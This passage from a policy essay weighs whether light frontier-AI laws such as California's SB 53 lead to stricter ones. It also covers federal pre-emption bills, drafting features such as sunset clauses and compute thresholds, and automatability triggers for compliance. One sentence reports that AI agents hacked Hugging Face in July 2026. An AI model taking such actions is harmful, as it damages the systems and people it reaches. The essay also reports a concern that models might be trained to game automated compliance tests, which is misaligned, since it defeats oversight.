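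SB 53 therefore probably shaped AB 1 and helped legislators write it faster, but the incidents better explain why they wanted it. SB 53 could still matter a lot as a precedent if a few months' head start decides whether a strict law passes while the public is alarmed. That will be easier to judge once the legislature has voted.

### Early rules that governments revoked or postponed

The closest federal equivalent of SB 53 was the reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized its reporting rule.

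The reporting duty cost little to meet, but that did not protect it or lead to a stricter federal rule. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, the White House briefly considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June set up only a voluntary system, according to CSIS.

Biden's order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and CSIS says it inspired the high compute thresholds in later state bills. SB 53 uses the same figure. A first rule can thus influence other governments' laws even after its own government drops it. Here it influenced a definition, and AB 1 would now replace the figure with a lower one.

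The White House also showed that a government can impose harsh restrictions without passing a light rule first. On 12 June it used an export control directive to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This was far more severe than anything in SB 53.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Companies were due to comply from August 2026, but the proposal allowed a delay until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It did not postpone the lighter and narrower duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and are the part of the law closest to SB 53.

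In May 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a rewrite, so in August 2025 they postponed the law to the end of June 2026.

The European and Colorado delays are weak evidence about rules as light as SB 53, because both laws covered many ordinary businesses and so had many more opponents than a rule for a handful of frontier developers. The delays do show that a government can pass a demanding AI law and then back away from it before anyone has to comply, so even if AB 1 or SB 27 passes, its requirements might not take effect as planned.

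Biden's reporting duty is the more worrying case for supporters of light rules, because it cost companies so little. It was also unusually easy to remove, since a president can revoke an executive order alone. Repealing SB 53 would take a vote in both houses of California's legislature and normally the governor's signature, although Congress could override it without California's consent.

### Would Congress block state rules or add to them?

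Federal attempts to stop state AI laws began before SB 53 passed. In summer 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override existing and future state laws.

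SB 53 may have strengthened this campaign but cannot have started it. States had introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, and the companies complained about the combined burden. If California had rejected SB 53, the White House would very likely still have wanted to override the others.

The latest version is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released but nobody has formally introduced. According to Newsweek, its three-year ban on state rules for model development might conflict with some of the testing duties and controls in California's new bills. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, California might be unable to enforce those provisions until mid-2030. A state that had relied on a light law as a step toward a strict one would lose those three years, a long time in AI development.

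By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three other proposals that would leave stricter state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Effect on state laws |
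|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A federal framework in place of state rules on model development | Blocks them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger ones in force |

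None of the four is law. Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. California could have a strict law in force well before then.

The three newer proposals also help test whether SB 53 caused California's bills. Congress had passed no light rule for frontier developers, yet its members responded to the same year's incidents with proposals much like California's. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, as AB 1 would, and could limit the growth of capabilities, as SB 27 could. Members of Congress evidently did not need a light federal law before proposing strict ones.

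The comparison is imperfect because drafters of federal bills could learn from California. In June, CSIS described the state laws' main elements as an inspiration for a possible federal bill. California's bills also seem to have better prospects. The attorney general and the Assembly's speaker both back AB 1, while the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer. SB 53 may partly explain the difference, but most of it could be because Democrats control California's government and Republicans hold the White House.

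Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework for the whole country, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Companies that want uniform rules have a reason to resist the second option, because they could face a new federal regulator as well as AB 1, SB 27 and any laws other states pass.

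## When is a modest rule worth pursuing, and how should it be designed?

Someone who wants strict AI regulation can reasonably endorse a modest rule if it is likely to help even slightly. Spending a year campaigning for it makes sense only if campaigning for the strict rule would achieve less. Someone who likes the modest rule but fears a strict one should look most closely at how legislators have drafted it, because some features make a rule easier to tighten later and others make it harder.

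### Campaigning for a light rule or a strict one

Dickens (2026) argues in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* that weak rules are good but strong ones are a lot better. Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, and thinks weak rules are unlikely to prevent human extinction on their own. Working on weak rules also takes time away from strong ones. Dickens therefore leans towards campaigning for strong rules directly, but concedes that the arguments for this are far from definitive.

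How much this opportunity cost matters depends on what a supporter does. A public statement in favour of SB 53 took little time, and SB 53 was not competing with a stricter bill. A long campaign uses money and staff that could have gone elsewhere, so it needs a comparison:

**gain from a campaign = increase in the rule's chance of passing × value of the rule**

In the original example, a precedent effect of 5 percentage points made the first rule worth +4 to people who valued the stronger rule at +100. A campaign that raises the first rule's chance of passing by 30 points therefore gains them 1.2. With the same resources, a direct campaign for the stronger rule would match this if it raised that rule's chance by only 1.2 points. The comparison changes a lot with the precedent effect:

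| Precedent effect | Value of the first rule | Gain from raising its chance by 30 points | Increase in the stronger rule's chance that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 points | +9 | 2.7 | 2.7 points |
| +5 points | +4 | 1.2 | 1.2 points |
| +2 points | +1 | 0.3 | 0.3 points |
| 0 | −1 | −0.3 | None needed |

The table shows that a large effect on an easy bill may be worth no more than a tiny effect on a hard one. It can't settle the question, because nobody can measure a campaign's effect on a strict bill to within a point. A losing campaign for a strict bill can also help a light one, as SB 1047 may have helped SB 53. If a direct campaign raised the first rule's chance by 10 points in this way, it would gain a further 0.4.

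Dickens also worries about regulation fatigue, in which people ask why they need more rules when they already have some. Fatigue is one reason the precedent effect could be smaller or negative, so subtracting it separately in the formula would count it twice.

The other worry is that an organisation that demands a worldwide halt may confuse people by endorsing a transparency law. Dickens expects most people to understand and a few to be confused, but even a little confusion could matter. If an endorsement raises the first rule's chance of passing by half a point, a fall of just 0.02 points in the stronger rule's chance would cancel the benefit. An organisation can reduce this risk by saying in the same statement that the first rule isn't enough.

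Some light rules are also more useful to this camp than others. Dickens sees almost no downside to whistleblower protection, which could expose dangerous behaviour and increase support for strong rules. Requiring developers to publish safety frameworks is only a small gain, since most frontier developers already do. Requiring them to notify a government of large training runs may achieve little alone, but any later limit on training would need it.

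### Less time for a second step

Passing a modest rule first and a stronger one later takes time. SB 53 became law in September 2025. If AB 1 passes in 2027 and follows the usual schedule, it will take effect in January 2028, more than two years later. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, in which case a stronger rule in 2028 might come too late.

Suppose a strict rule has an 80% chance of arriving in time if legislators pass it directly, but only a 50% chance if a light rule has to come first. The precedent effect is then worth 2.5 instead of 5, and the light rule is worth 1.5 instead of 4. A campaign that raises the light rule's chance of passing by 30 percentage points gains 0.45. A direct campaign for the strict rule would match that by raising its chance of passing by less than 0.6 points. If passing the light rule first left only a 20% chance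 of the strict rule arriving in time, the light rule would be worth nothing to this camp.

Short timelines favour the light rule, however, when it is the only one on offer. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, made this argument to writers who wanted rules against AI catastrophes but opposed New York's RAISE Act. Their objections, such as vague terms and limited enforcement budgets, would apply to almost any law. Salib thought critics should reject a bill only if they could describe a better one and had reason to expect a legislature to offer it. Otherwise they would probably get a worse law or none, and waiting four years for another president would be "an eternity in the world of AI".

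Salib expected no federal action on AI safety soon, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on it. But by then California lawmakers had proposed stricter bills, so Salib's test no longer supports only light rules. Mowshowitz endorsed both AB 1 and the more aggressive SB 27. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would have rejected a bill like SB 27 for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

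### When a popular rule fails because of what might follow

Volokh calls it a "slippery slope inefficiency" when a rule that would pass on its merits fails because swing voters reasonably fear what it will lead to.

Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 30 want both the modest rule and the stronger one, 30 want neither, and a middle group of 40 want only the modest one. As in the earlier example, the middle group values the modest rule at +1 on its merits and the stronger rule at −100. If they think passing the modest rule makes the stronger one 5 percentage points more likely, the modest rule's value to them falls to −4. They then vote against it, and it fails 30 to 70 instead of passing 70 to 30.

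Better drafting could get the first rule passed by weakening the precedent it sets. If the precedent effect fell to half a point, the middle group would value the first rule at +0.5 and vote for it. People who want the stronger rule would value the first rule at +1.5 instead of +6, but it would pass instead of failing, so both groups would gain from the weaker precedent in this case.

Volokh argues that a strong constitutional right can make people more willing to accept small burdens, since courts will block large ones. Someone who trusts the courts to protect gun ownership has less reason to fear gun registration. He adds that courts can also let legislators treat similar cases differently, so that a rule for one group doesn't lead to a ruling that extends it to another. Neither remedy is much use to legislators writing an AI bill, because they can't control how courts read the constitution.

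Legislators can more easily strike a two-sided bargain. Volokh points out that an ordinary compromise, such as passing a weakened version of a proposed gun restriction, is still a win for one side and may give it momentum. If the bill also relaxes an existing gun law, neither side appears to be winning. An AI bill could combine new reporting duties with a promise to accept reports that companies already file elsewhere, a concession OpenAI requested in 2025.

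Legislators can also write limits into the rule itself:

- A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless legislators renew it.
- A cost ceiling suspends some duties once a company's compliance cost passes a fixed amount.
- A limit on agency power lets only the legislature widen the rule's coverage or add new duties.

These limits would have restrained much of the growth in California's environmental law and American nuclear regulation, since courts and regulators were responsible for a lot of it. They offer much less protection against a new statute, because legislators can repeal a sunset clause or cost ceiling in the same bill that imposes the stronger rule. SB 53 left decisions about its coverage to the legislature, and fifteen months later AB 1 proposed to widen that coverage. Volokh similarly doubts that bargains between interest groups will last, since a future legislature may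 overturn them.

People who fear that a modest rule will lead to a stronger one should ask who would impose the stronger one. If they mainly fear that courts and regulators would, careful drafting can remove much of the danger. If they fear a later vote, they may do better to accept a good first rule and prepare to win that vote.

### Should supporters state their further aims?

Supporters who admit they want stronger rules later will alarm some of the people whose votes they need. Volokh argues that opponents can sensibly adopt an "ad hominem heuristic", a presumption against even modest proposals from groups that want radical ones. Most voters can't estimate how a bill will affect later ones, but they can find out who backs it. Volokh adds that if a proposal is too modest to achieve its backers' stated goals, opponents have more reason to expect another.

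Proponents of a modest rule who deny having further aims can lose credibility if they later pursue a stronger one. In 1993 the vice-chair of a health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and that the commission's concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. She may have been sincere, since the commission's members or their views could have changed in seven years, but anyone who remembered her statement would have had less reason to believe a similar assurance afterwards.

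The same calculation can include the harm from concealment. Suppose supporters raise the first rule's chance of passing by 10 points by hiding their wish for a stronger rule, a gain of 0.4. If opponents expose them, distrust lowers the stronger rule's chance by one point, a loss of 1. Concealment is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 40%.

In AI policy the chance is close to 100%, because supporters have already published their plans where a lobbyist could find them in minutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how a duty to notify governments of training runs could become a duty to submit risk assessments, and eventually a requirement to get regulators' approval. Reports on data centres could likewise lead to inspections. The paper also predicts that existing structures will create pressure to close loopholes. Singer, Ziosi and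 colleagues say that California will need to go beyond SB 53.

Opponents are also tempted to hide their reasons. Volokh notes that someone who fears a movement's momentum may claim that its modest proposal is bad in itself. Admitting the real reason can seem unfair or ill-mannered. Supporters then waste effort answering objections that were never decisive. If opponents said they feared a licensing system, supporters could offer limits on the agency's power.

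Supporters of a modest rule would probably do better to state the conditions under which they would seek a stronger one than to say nothing or simply demand more. They could say, for example, that they will seek mandatory outside testing if incident reports show repeated loss of control, and will drop the idea if several years of good reporting show none. Someone who wants strict rules whatever the reports show shouldn't make that promise, because it would be dishonest.

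### Which way do the design features push?

Most features can make a stronger rule either more or less likely, depending on the details:

| Feature | Helps a stronger rule if | Hinders it if |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | The rule tightens unless legislators object | The rule expires unless legislators renew it |
| Adjustable threshold | Officials can lower it without a vote | It rises automatically as AI development grows |
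| Evidence gathering | Reports reveal serious dangers | Thorough reports reveal few |
| Staffed office | Officials find gaps and can run a larger system | Officials conclude that the present rule is enough |
| Pre-emption | States may exceed a federal minimum | States may not pass stricter rules |

When a rule has a review date, what happens if legislators can't agree matters more than the date itself, so a bill's opponents should read that provision more carefully. Suppose there is a 30% chance that legislators tighten the rule, a 20% chance that they repeal it and a 50% chance of deadlock. An ordinary review leaves the rule unchanged in a deadlock. A sunset clause ends it, so the chance that the rule disappears rises from 20% to 70%. If the rule instead tightens automatically in a deadlock, the chance of a stricter rule rises from 30% to 80%.

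A fixed compute threshold can cover different companies and models over time. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, note that training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million in 2023, when governments began to use 10²⁶ as a threshold. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross it. Newer models can also make up for less training by doing more computation when they answer a question, so some capable models may stay below the threshold. A test based on a company's total spending on AI partly avoids both problems. People who worry that a rule will gradually cover more companies should prefer a spending threshold that rises with inflation, perhaps combined with a compute threshold.

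Evidence gathering is the easiest feature for supporters and opponents to accept, but only if the evidence could weaken either side's case. Supporters want reports of near misses as well as injuries, while opponents should want companies to report their hours of compliance work and any delays. Legislators could then use both to judge whether a stronger rule would be worth the added work and delay.

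AB 1 would create a staffed office, the California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, and such offices tend to make stronger rules more likely. Legislators who want a more neutral office could require it to recommend which duties to remove as well as which to add.

In a two-sided bargain, the concession companies are most likely to demand is federal pre-emption of state laws. Salib argued in 2025 that pre-emption was premature, because a single state law on catastrophic AI risk had no others to conflict with, later states might copy it, and Congress could step in if conflicting laws appeared. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws that differed on outside evaluations, which gave companies a better case for uniform rules. If supporters of strict rules have to concede pre-emption, they should insist on an end date, such as the three-year limit that Newsweek describes in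 the draft Great American AI Act.

### Waiting until AI makes compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a different way to control costs. They expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, including running safety evaluations, compiling transparency reports and notifying regulators of incidents. A legislature could therefore pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of the work cheaply, a condition they call an *automatability trigger*.

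Their example is a ban on exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and could greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The ban would start one month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated tool could:

1. identify the models the law covers, wrongly flagging no more than 1% of other models and missing no more than 1% of covered ones;
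2. test a model for no more than $10,000, on fair terms for every company;
3. produce a summary that people can easily check.

The figures are only illustrations. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) present the idea as a trade between people who want regulation and people who fear regulating too early. The first group agrees to wait, and the second commits to a rule that will take effect when AI has advanced enough to automate compliance. Nobody knows how fast AI will progress, so a fixed start date could be too early or too late. The trigger adjusts to that progress, and AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous.

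For someone worried about a slippery slope, the trigger caps costs for every company, whereas a revenue threshold only ensures that rich companies pay. For a start-up with $5 million in revenue, one $10,000 test would cost 0.2% of revenue. Someone who wants a strict rule gets a definite commitment instead of a hoped-for precedent, although a later legislature could still repeal the trigger.

The plan depends on the compliance tools arriving before the danger, and O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the danger may come first. AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law delayed until the tools are cheap might already be late for hacking. They also admit that a commerce secretary who disliked regulation could delay the finding.

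Accuracy is another difficulty. Suppose companies test 1,000 models, of which five are dangerous. A tool that catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones will produce about 15 warnings, two-thirds of them false. People would have to check each warning, which adds back some of the cost.

Some evidence suggests that AI can judge compliance. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had legal experts score 120 documents about fictional AI systems on a five-point scale for compliance with the EU's AI Act, then gave ten language models the same task. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert score on all but seven documents. The weakest, OpenAI's o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the documents.

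Newer models would probably do better, but the experts agreed with each other only moderately. On one document about credit scoring, two experts gave the highest score and one gave the lowest. A law can't sensibly demand an error rate of 1% on a question where experts disagree about the right answer. The experiment also didn't test whether a tool could catch a company that described its own system falsely, because an AI system had written the documents.

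In a podcast, *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein also told the pair that companies might train models to pass the automated test without making them safer. Frazier replied that they would have little incentive to do so, because the tool would only take over paperwork. But their paper suggests fewer inspections or some legal protection for companies that use an approved tool, which would give companies a reason to game the test. The paper also warns that someone could use the pathogen test to train a model that is better at making pathogens.

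Rozenshtein also doubted that large companies resist regulation mainly because of compliance costs, since they may simply dislike what a rule makes them do. O'Keefe answered that cheap compliance would let people argue directly about what the rule requires. Still, the objection limits where a trigger is useful. SB 53's paperwork is already cheap for the companies it fully covers, while AI can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait or remove the burden of a cap on training compute. The trigger suits rules between these extremes, such as mandatory testing that large developers could afford and small ones could not.

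Marino and Lane make a stronger case for automation. They argue that human experts won't be able to check systems of hundreds of AI agents quickly enough, however much companies spend. If they are right, strict rules may not work without automated compliance, so people who support such rules have a reason to fund the tools even if they reject the trigger.

The companies with the best AI might have little reason to build tools that would bring a rule into force, but O'Keefe expects other firms to build them on top of existing models, and Frazier thinks governments would pay for them. Rozenshtein raised an objection that a critic focused on safety might make, which is that legislators could treat AI as regulators have often treated car emissions, by setting a deadline and leaving manufacturers to find the technology. Frazier was open to combining the two approaches, so that a rule would start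 when a cheap tool appeared or after a fixed period, such as 18 months or three years, whichever came first. The deadline would remove most of the incentive to stall and keep a hostile official from delaying the rule forever, but compliance might not be cheap when the rule begins.
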